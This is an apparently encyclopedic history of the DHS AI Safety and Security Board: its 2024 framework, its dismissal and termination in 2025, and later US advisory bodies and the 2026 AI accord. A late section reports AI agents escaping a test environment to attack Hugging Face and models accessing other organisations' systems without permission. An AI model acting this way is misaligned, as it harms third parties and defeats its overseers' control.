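The framework was more favorable to regulation than the official who promoted it. In another sentence that Federal News Network quotes, DHS wrote that laws and regulations should protect fundamental rights, drive innovation, make different legal requirements more consistent, simplify compliance and clarify how to report incidents. Hewitt might have wanted the first of these goals and Microsoft most of the others, so the list looks very much like a compromise between different interests.

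### Comparison with earlier commitments

Little in the framework was new to the large AI developers. Eight of the ten technology companies on the board had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for risks in areas including biology, cybersecurity and bias. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, help outsiders report flaws, publish their models' limitations, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and study risks to privacy. Almost all of these promises have counterparts among the tasks DHS gave developers.

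The newer version is weaker in places. According to Morrison Foerster, DHS asked developers to identify AI-generated content "where technically feasible and commercially reasonable", and a company can usually find a commercial reason not to. The companies had also made their 2023 promises in their own names, so journalists could later check them one by one, whereas in 2024 DHS issued recommendations that the board's members endorsed as a group.

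Mayorkas claimed that the framework was "far more detailed and inclusive than voluntary commitments previously made", according to Miliard. It was more inclusive. The 2023 commitments covered companies that develop AI, and included no guidance for a railway or a hospital on what to ask before buying from them. DHS added the cloud companies that host AI and the operators that buy it. It also connected the groups, so that a developer shares its test results with a utility and receives the utility's performance data.

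The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published in January 2023, already applied to operators because it was for any organisation that makes or uses AI. Morrison Foerster called it a "higher-level educational tool". The steps it recommends, which CISA had followed in April, all happen within one organisation. Our water utility could follow every step and still not know whether it or the software firm was responsible for testing for burst mains. DHS answered such questions, at least in general terms, and for many of its recommendations cited technical documents with further instructions.

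CISA's April guidelines had already covered critical infrastructure, but only for owners and operators. In November, DHS added the rest of the supply chain. Morrison Foerster also described the DHS document as the first AI framework specific to American critical infrastructure, which is only partly right given the April guidelines.

The European Union had chosen binding rules instead. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management of critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, a company must assess and reduce its risks, keep records that let others trace the system's results, and provide for human oversight. These duties had not yet taken effect in November 2024. They resemble several of the tasks DHS recommended, but a European regulator would eventually be able to fine a developer that failed to carry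 them out.

### Reception and adoption

Much of the published praise came from people who had worked on the framework or belonged to the same administration. Krishna called it a "powerful tool" for guiding responsible AI, and Benioff of Salesforce said it would encourage collaboration. Huang said its principles would "help us safeguard society". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would complement her department's work. These statements show that the members were willing to support the text in public, but they are poor evidence of its quality. They also raise a slight concern that the framework may require little of companies, since companies seldom welcome a document that will cost them much money.

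Law firms, which had no part in writing the framework, also responded positively. Morrison Foerster found the recommendations targeted and practical, and Baker McKenzie called the framework "groundbreaking". Law firms want clients to hire them to interpret new guidance, so they may slightly overstate its importance.

Silva (2024) was a bit more cautious in *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure*, a summary from the University of Hawaii–West Oahu. He welcomed the framework but thought most organisations would have to adapt it to their own industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. This is probably the most useful criticism from that month. A recommendation to establish "appropriate human oversight" can mean an engineer watching a screen all night at a chemical plant but a weekly review at a postal sorting centre.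 Mayorkas, who had about two months left in office, seems to have recognised the problem. According to Baker McKenzie, he wrote in his covering letter that he planned to work with infrastructure companies on versions for individual sectors.

Most of the doubts that November concerned the incoming president, Donald Trump, who had said he would repeal Executive Order 14110. Reporters asked Mayorkas several times what would then happen to the framework and the board. *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure* (Boak, 2024), an Associated Press report, quoted him as saying that policy would be "the president-elect's prerogative". He hoped the board would continue, but said the framework "will endure" in any case because the board's members supported it.

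He had a point, since companies didn't need an executive order to follow voluntary advice, and Trump could not repeal a company's own testing procedures. Baker McKenzie also thought the framework was more likely to last than the board, because industry had contributed so much to it. But Mayorkas also wanted it to be a "living document", which meant somebody at DHS would have to collect comments, write the sector versions and publish revisions. If the new secretary wasn't interested, companies could keep using the 2024 text, but it would not be updated as the technology changed.

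Mayorkas relied on the board's members to spread the framework by applying it in their own organisations and then persuading others in their industries. This could have worked for airlines, since Delta's competitors and suppliers pay attention to it. It would have been harder in banking, food or nuclear power, where no member had a company that could set an example. Mayorkas also hoped for adoption abroad and, according to Government Technology, mentioned making AI standards consistent "across the Atlantic", although European companies would soon be subject to a binding law.

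There is very little evidence that anyone put the recommendations into practice. FedScoop's report of Mayorkas's talks with companies about implementing them gives no names or examples. The city of Seattle published its support on 26 November without announcing any change to its utilities. A week earlier, WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) encouraged members that used AI, or were considering it, to review the framework. Some of them may have acted on it, but the notice doesn't show that any utility changed how it buys software.

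DHS was in a good position to adopt the framework's advice for the public sector. It had finished its three generative AI pilots in late October, and Mayorkas said the department was building the successful ones into its operations. Federal News Network reported that the immigration service had used its tool to train officers and not to decide anyone's eligibility, which fits the recommendation to keep people in charge of consequential decisions. It also reported that investigators had summarised law enforcement reports with an open-source model and liked its flexibility. But DHS had designed all three pilots months before it published the framework, so they show at most that the department already agreed with some of the advice.

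No company appears to have announced before the end of January 2025 that it had changed a practice because of the framework. Some may have made changes without announcing them, and eleven weeks that included Christmas is a short time to rewrite a procurement policy. DHS had not asked companies to report back, so it had no systematic way to find out. A large developer that had been testing its models for dangerous capabilities since 2023 could also truthfully claim to follow the recommendation to do so without having changed anything. In January, Morrison Foerster wrote only that the recommendations "may become industry standard".

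## Dismissal and termination, January to March 2025

DHS dismissed every member of the board on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, but the board continued to exist without them until 7 March. A common but mistaken account is that the Trump administration abolished the board in January.

### The first day

Benjamine Huffman ran the department for five days, until the Senate confirmed Kristi Noem as secretary. On 20 January he sent the members of all DHS advisory committees a memorandum ending their memberships immediately. He cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, as quoted in TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*. He told the members they were welcome to reapply.

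The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* pointed out that this invitation suggested the committees would continue. Satter, who saw the memorandum, wrote for Reuters that it was unclear how many committees the new administration would keep. Other journalists treated the dismissals as the end of the committees. SecurityWeek, for example, titled its article *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, though DHS had only removed that board's members. The mistake about the AI board may have started the same way.

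Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day, which made the mistake easier to make. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump later said he had rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. In the order's opening paragraphs, he complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

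The revocation did not automatically end the board, because the board had a second legal basis in the Homeland Security Act. Trump left the act unchanged, and he included the usual clause preserving the powers that the law gives to department heads. But he told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind or change it where appropriate. That review presumably covered the board.

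Dismissing the members did not end the board either, because the founding notice did not provide for it to lapse without them. The secretary remained on it as chair, so from 20 January its only member was Huffman, and then Noem, who could have revived it at any time by appointing new members.

### The February order and the March notice

On 19 February Trump signed Executive Order 14217, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (White House, 2025). He told the heads of five agencies to terminate six advisory committees within 14 days, including one on long COVID and one on credit unions. None of the six was at DHS. He also gave three of his assistants 30 days, until 21 March, to send him a list of other committees and government bodies they considered unnecessary.

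Noem acted two weeks before that deadline. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which appeared in the Federal Register on 13 March, DHS announced that she had terminated eight bodies effective 7 March:

- the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board
- the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council
- the Cyber Investigations Advisory Board
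- the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee
- the Homeland Security Academic Partnership Council
- the Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee
- the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program
- the Tribal Homeland Security Advisory Council

DHS cited Executive Order 14217 and said that ending the eight was in the department's "best interest". It gave no separate reason for any of them and did not say whether the president's assistants had asked for these eight or Noem had picked them herself. Michael Miron, who had signed the board's founding notice less than a year earlier, also signed the termination notice.

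The termination notice wrongly implies that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applied to the board. DHS terminated all eight bodies under FACA "as well as" section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, but Mayorkas had exempted the board from FACA. The mistake probably has no legal consequence, because section 871 was enough by itself. DHS had written one paragraph for all eight bodies, some of which did operate under FACA, and apparently didn't distinguish between them.

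### Why DHS dismissed the members

Huffman's memorandum is poor evidence of what the new administration thought about AI safety, because he also dismissed the members of DHS's other advisory committees. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, attached a list of 35 DHS committees to his 29 January letter to Noem. The list included committees on towing vessels, commercial fishing, customs fees and the National Fire Academy. According to Blad (2025), the dismissed members of a school safety board included parents whose children had died in school shootings.

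There was also a smaller precedent. Mayorkas had fired the members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council, the secretary's general advisory committee, and then appointed new ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)*. Brian Harrell, a former DHS assistant secretary (not Bruce Harrell, the mayor on the board), told The Record that "most committees are political in nature". He said the administration needed "ideological synergies" to reduce risks quickly.

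That is a more believable reason than saving money, because a board of 22 outsiders meant to meet quarterly can't have cost the department much. An unnamed senior DHS official also gave a more political reason than Huffman had. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, the official said DHS would no longer tolerate committees that pushed agendas undermining national security, "the President's agenda" or Americans' constitutional rights. The official didn't say which committees had done so.

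Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had advised DHS under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, called the dismissals "a dangerous move, based solely on politics" in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He recalled a form on which DHS had asked committee members for their party. Answering was voluntary, and the department wanted to show that it had not favoured either side. A colleague wrote "liberal Democrat" and still got his seat. Bellovin expected the new committees to tell Trump what he wanted to hear. His account helps correct Brian Harrell's, but it covers only two committees, neither of them the AI board.

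The board's record probably played no part in the January decision. Huffman dismissed the members of at least 35 committees on his first day, and he is very unlikely to have read what each had produced.

### Why Noem ended the board

In March Noem was choosing between committees, so that decision needs a different explanation. She renewed the Homeland Security Advisory Council on 5 March, two days before the terminations took effect, and found it necessary in the public interest. She cut its maximum size from 40 members to 35 and gave all members three-year terms. Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, also told senators in February that the department would bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board "at the right time", MeriTalk reported. So DHS still wanted some outside advice, including on technology.

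Peters's list helps explain which committees were vulnerable. Congress had created 20 of the 35, so Noem could not simply abolish them. Earlier secretaries had chosen to create most of the others. Peters attributed only four to presidential orders: the AI board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, and a committee on telecommunications. Of these four, the AI board was the only one whose order Trump had revoked and the only one Noem terminated.

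Four cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the revocation mattered indirectly. After 20 January, no executive order required DHS to have the board. It became one of the committees that a secretary could keep or drop, and Noem dropped most of those on Peters's list.

It is harder to say how far she was also acting out of hostility to Biden's AI policy. Trump was certainly hostile to it. He had promised during the campaign to rescind Biden's order, as Frazier (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, and on 23 January he signed a new order directing departments to review their AI work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. However, critics of Biden's order had mostly attacked its compulsory parts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Trump backers such as the venture capitalist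 Marc Andreessen objected to the scrutiny that came with having to share safety test results. The board, by contrast, could only advise, and Mayorkas had promoted its framework partly as a way to avoid hasty regulation. Neither Huffman nor Noem appears to have criticized the board by name.

The other seven terminations also suggest that the decision was not mainly about AI. The most consequential ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which gave companies and government agencies a legal way to discuss infrastructure threats in private. In *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*, Friedman (2025) called the council an important mechanism for cybersecurity work. On 14 March, the day after the notice appeared, officials told its members that they wanted to "get the same authorities through some other name", according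 to Hogan Lovells. Noem evidently abolished the council even though her own staff wanted its work to continue.

Friedman also quoted a statement that the secretary had identified the council as one of eight committees that had each "fulfilled its purpose". This was close to a stock phrase that spring, so it is weak evidence of a judgement on the board's record. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quoted nearly the same words in a report on the closure of government science committees, one of which had met only once. The Agriculture Department also ended seven committees in May, and the Commerce Department ended several in June, including three that advised the Census Bureau, according to The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025).

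If anything in the board's record counted against it, it was most likely the attention to civil rights in its membership and in the framework. In the order revoking Biden's order, Trump told every agency to end what he called "unlawful and radical DEI ideology", meaning programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion. Officials who disliked those programmes might well have disliked the board. But this is a guess, and Noem could have solved that problem by appointing different people, since the board was already empty.

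The simplest explanation is that Noem was under pressure to cut committees and the board was easy to cut. It had no members, no law or order required it, and the secretary who had picked its members had left office.

### The objections

In his letter, Peters accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the old ones before replacements were ready. He asked Noem to reinstate the dismissed advisers or quickly appoint qualified people. He discussed school safety, shipping on the Great Lakes and aviation security, and gave a paragraph to the Cyber Safety Review Board. He named the AI board only in the attached list.

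Nine days after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Peters cited it as the board's only legal authority, yet he described the committees on his list as active. The board did still exist, but only because of a statute he had not cited.

Other Democrats campaigned for particular committees. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York demanded the return of the aviation security committee, which was created after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 and had support among the victims' families. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, worried about the Cyber Safety Review Board, as did four senators who wrote to Noem in May. Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House committee, answered that Trump's new DHS leadership should have "the opportunity to decide the future" of that board.

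The Cyber Safety Review Board got most of the attention because the dismissals had interrupted its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The hackers had obtained call records and private communications of government officials and of people working on both 2024 presidential campaigns. Katie Moussouris, a former member of that board, told Axios that any new members would probably have to start from scratch (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). She said the interview notes would survive, but in her experience only people who had attended the interviews could turn them into a report.

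Axios named the AI board among those that had lost their members, but quoted nobody about it. The board's work was harder to defend in public than an investigation into how Chinese hackers had got into the telephone network. It had no known investigation under way, and because it met in private, outsiders could not say what the dismissals had interrupted. The clearest loss was probably the sector-specific versions of its voluntary framework, which Mayorkas had promised in November.

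If any of the AI board's members protested in public, it attracted little notice, but that doesn't show that they approved. TechTarget contacted nine current or former members of the Cyber Safety Review Board about the dismissals, and almost all declined to comment, were unavailable or did not reply. Chief executives had even more reason to avoid a quarrel with a new president over an unpaid advisory post, and some could reach him without the board. On 21 January, the day after DHS dismissed him, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for AI.

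## Who has advised the US government on AI since the board ended

On the board, AI developers, infrastructure companies and civil rights groups advised the Secretary of Homeland Security together. Since March 2025, the government has taken such advice through separate channels. Infrastructure companies got a new set of councils at DHS, technology executives and investors filled a White House science council, and the heads of the largest AI companies dealt with President Trump directly. No civil rights leaders are known to sit on any of the councils.

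### The framework and the action plan

Mayorkas had promised to keep the framework up to date, but he and the board were both gone by March 2025. It is unclear whether DHS has since withdrawn, archived or revised the text. One 2026 report described the framework as new and said it covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The report may describe a revision, which DHS would have made without the board, or it may wrongly present the 2024 document as new.

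Trump set out his own plans for AI in infrastructure in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. He told DHS to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It was to work with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. It would cover several sectors, unlike WaterISAC, so a bank that found a way to trick a widely used AI model could warn an electricity company that had bought the same model. Trump also asked DHS to advise companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities, a much narrower subject than the framework's.

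The AI information-sharing centre was still in development in February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, had argued for the simpler solution of using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. That makes some sense, because a small utility with no security specialist has little use for a second stream of warnings.

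A related project moved faster. By 2026 AI models had become so good at finding software flaws that the volume of reports was itself a problem. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for these flaws, which they launched that summer as Gold Eagle. It checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that the Pentagon helps to run it and that AI developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle gave companies a place to send at least one kind of warning that the framework had recommended, but it does not advise the secretary on policy.

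### New councils for infrastructure

Replacing the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which Noem had terminated along with the board, took longer than her officials had suggested in March 2025. For more than a year, companies and the government had no formal framework for coordinating on infrastructure cybersecurity, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that operators had felt blindsided and that many had lost access to federal threat intelligence. A source told the outlet that Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor as secretary, sympathised with the operators and wanted to repair the relationship with them.

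On 1 July 2026 DHS announced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has four kinds of council, which cover single sectors, threats that cross sectors, industries and regions. CISA appoints the members from companies, trade associations, state and local governments and elsewhere. They advise the secretary through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026).

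ANCHOR-CI is legally very similar to the AI board. DHS founded both under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. Edwards (2026) notes in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the secretary can extend. DHS exempted both bodies from the Federal Advisory Committee Act and gave the same reason each time. It had also exempted the terminated council, in 2006, although CyberScoop called the exemption a key difference between that council and ANCHOR-CI. These exemptions suggest that secretaries of both parties have preferred to take advice on infrastructure in private.

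The new councils are better suited than the board to finding out what operators need, because a system with a council for each sector is unlikely to leave out banks, hospitals and railways, as the board did. It is less clear who will discuss AI. A cross-sector council could do so, and AI companies could join one, but CyberScoop's examples of emerging threats are cyber attacks and newly discovered software flaws. A civil rights group might qualify under "other sources", though neither DHS nor CISA appears to have invited one.

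Infrastructure companies have also organised without the government. A private alliance of nearly 50 companies said in a press release of 25 November 2026 that chief executives from six more sectors had joined (carried by Business News This Week as *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*). That gives it members in 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, all except dams, emergency services, government facilities and nuclear power. The board's members worked mainly in five. The alliance published advice for chief executives and their technical staff on preparing for AI-driven cyber attacks. Mayorkas had wanted this sort of practical document from the board, but the companies wrote it for each other and have no formal role in advising the government.

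### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

On 25 March 2026 the White House named 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is now the most prominent group of outsiders advising the president on AI. Trump's officials have since assigned it a study of AI risk. The council is not a direct successor to the board, because it covers all of science and technology and presidents have had a similar body since 1933.

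*Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) lists the members. Five run technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman. Three more made their careers at such companies: Google co-founder Sergey Brin, former Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Jacob DeWitte runs a company developing nuclear fission reactors, and Bob Mumgaard runs one developing fusion reactors. Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg are investors. The last member, John Martinis, is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

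The table compares the council with the board, using the same groups as before plus one for investors. It leaves out the council's co-chairs, the venture capitalist David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

| Group | DHS board, April 2024 | Science council, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company, including founders and former executives | 10 | 8 |
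| Other company | 3 | 2 |
| Investor | 0 | 2 |
| Public official | 3 | 0 |
| Civil rights or civil liberties group | 3 | 0 |
| Research or testing organisation | 2 | 0 |
| University | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 13 |

Business held 13 of the board's 22 seats and holds 12 of the council's 13. Unlike the board, the council has no civil rights leaders, governor or mayor. There is still one federal official, Kratsios, who has the job Arati Prabhakar held when she sat on the board. Academics lost little representation, because the board had only one member from a university. But nobody on the council tests AI systems or studies their effects from outside the industry, as Chowdhury and Turner Lee did.

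Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) criticized the panel for an "almost complete absence of scientists". This is right if scientists are counted by occupation, but Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all have doctorates in physics or engineering. The article noted that nine seats were still vacant, so the mix of members could change.

Only Huang and Su served on both the board and Trump's council. Trump chose Zuckerberg, whose company Mayorkas had left out, and Brin, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, which had all been represented on the board. Goldman remarked on the absence of Altman and Elon Musk, though Musk had led Trump's cost-cutting office and Altman had stood beside the president to announce Stargate. Council membership is evidently a poor measure of access to the president, as events that autumn confirmed.

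### The accord of 29 September 2026

Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported an incident. Trump still opposed new regulation. On 29 September he and six executives signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term where the law allows. Researchers normally reserve it for AI far more capable than any human.

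The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of checks on its most advanced models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that hack into systems unintentionally.
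2. An internal team that verifies that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

On dangerous models, the accord goes well beyond the 2024 framework. DHS only asked developers to "support" independent assessments, while the accord requires a named committee to hear the results and act. The accord also covers models still in training, which the framework largely missed. But the old weakness remains in the third layer. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing, so each company can presumably choose its own auditor.

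The accord is much less useful for infrastructure. For example, it contains nothing about who should test for burst mains when a water utility buys an AI tool for its pumps. No infrastructure operator signed it, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which host much of the AI that operators use.

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that the measures might one day become law. These meetings may become the closest equivalent to the old board's gatherings of AI chief executives, although Hewitt, Wiley and Givens were entitled to attend the board's meetings and are not entitled to attend these.

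### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and also named Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and government personnel chief Scott Kupor as members. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

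All four are officials, so the Super Intelligence Force makes policy and needs advice, whereas the board could only give advice. None of the four comes from AI research. According to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, all of them have law degrees. Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor helped build Andreessen's venture capital firm.

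The Force first met on 15 October and adopted a charter, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The Force exists for 120 days, which would take it to mid-February 2027. Clayton described three committees in an interview summarised in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee handles incident reports from AI companies, Ferguson's handles law enforcement, and Kupor's handles critical infrastructure. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a separate group on carrying out the accord.

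The Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department could act against wrongdoing under their existing powers. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force to coordinate such cases, and ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists only officials as members.

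It is surprising that the head of the personnel office is in charge of infrastructure, because DHS has an agency for that, CISA. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported the day after the announcement that CISA had no visible part in the Force, and Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported a month later that this had not changed. Experts told Geller that the Force could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA runs ANCHOR-CI and helps run Gold Eagle, so the Force's infrastructure committee could get much of what it needs by asking CISA, but it is not publicly known whether it has asked.

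On 12 November the Force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of being sued, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The question was urgent because a 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December. The old board's remit covered this subject, and its members from Delta and Seattle could have told the Force what operators feared.

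### Who advises the Force

The Force appears to have no standing board of outsiders. Its one formal source of outside advice is the science council, which it asked for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Sacks will lead the study. He gave up his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chairs the council, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*.

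This repeats the conflict of interest that critics saw in the DHS board, and in one respect makes it worse, because the science council has to judge how dangerous the most advanced models are. Zuckerberg and Huang run companies that make those models or the chips they need. Both also signed the accord whose adequacy the report might well question. Sacks could correct for this by calling in outside researchers, as DHS did for its 2024 weapons report, or the White House could appoint some to the vacant seats.

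The Force has also promised to talk to AI companies, consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and the police, and Trump added religious organisations. Givens's group could therefore still be heard, but only when the Force invites it, and it might not learn what the others said. Board members could at least answer AI companies in person.

By October 2026, a presidential task force had "model control" on its agenda, a subject the board members had not mentioned in their April 2024 statements. No independent catastrophic-risk researcher is known to be advising the task force. Within the government, such expertise is still most likely to be found at CAISI, which the 2025 action plan made responsible for testing advanced models for national security risks, though it is unclear how many people with Paul Christiano's background work there now. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds,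 a Republican, wanted the government to do more of this work itself. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a letter in which they urged the administration to require independent testing and to check whether models can escape the environments built to contain them.
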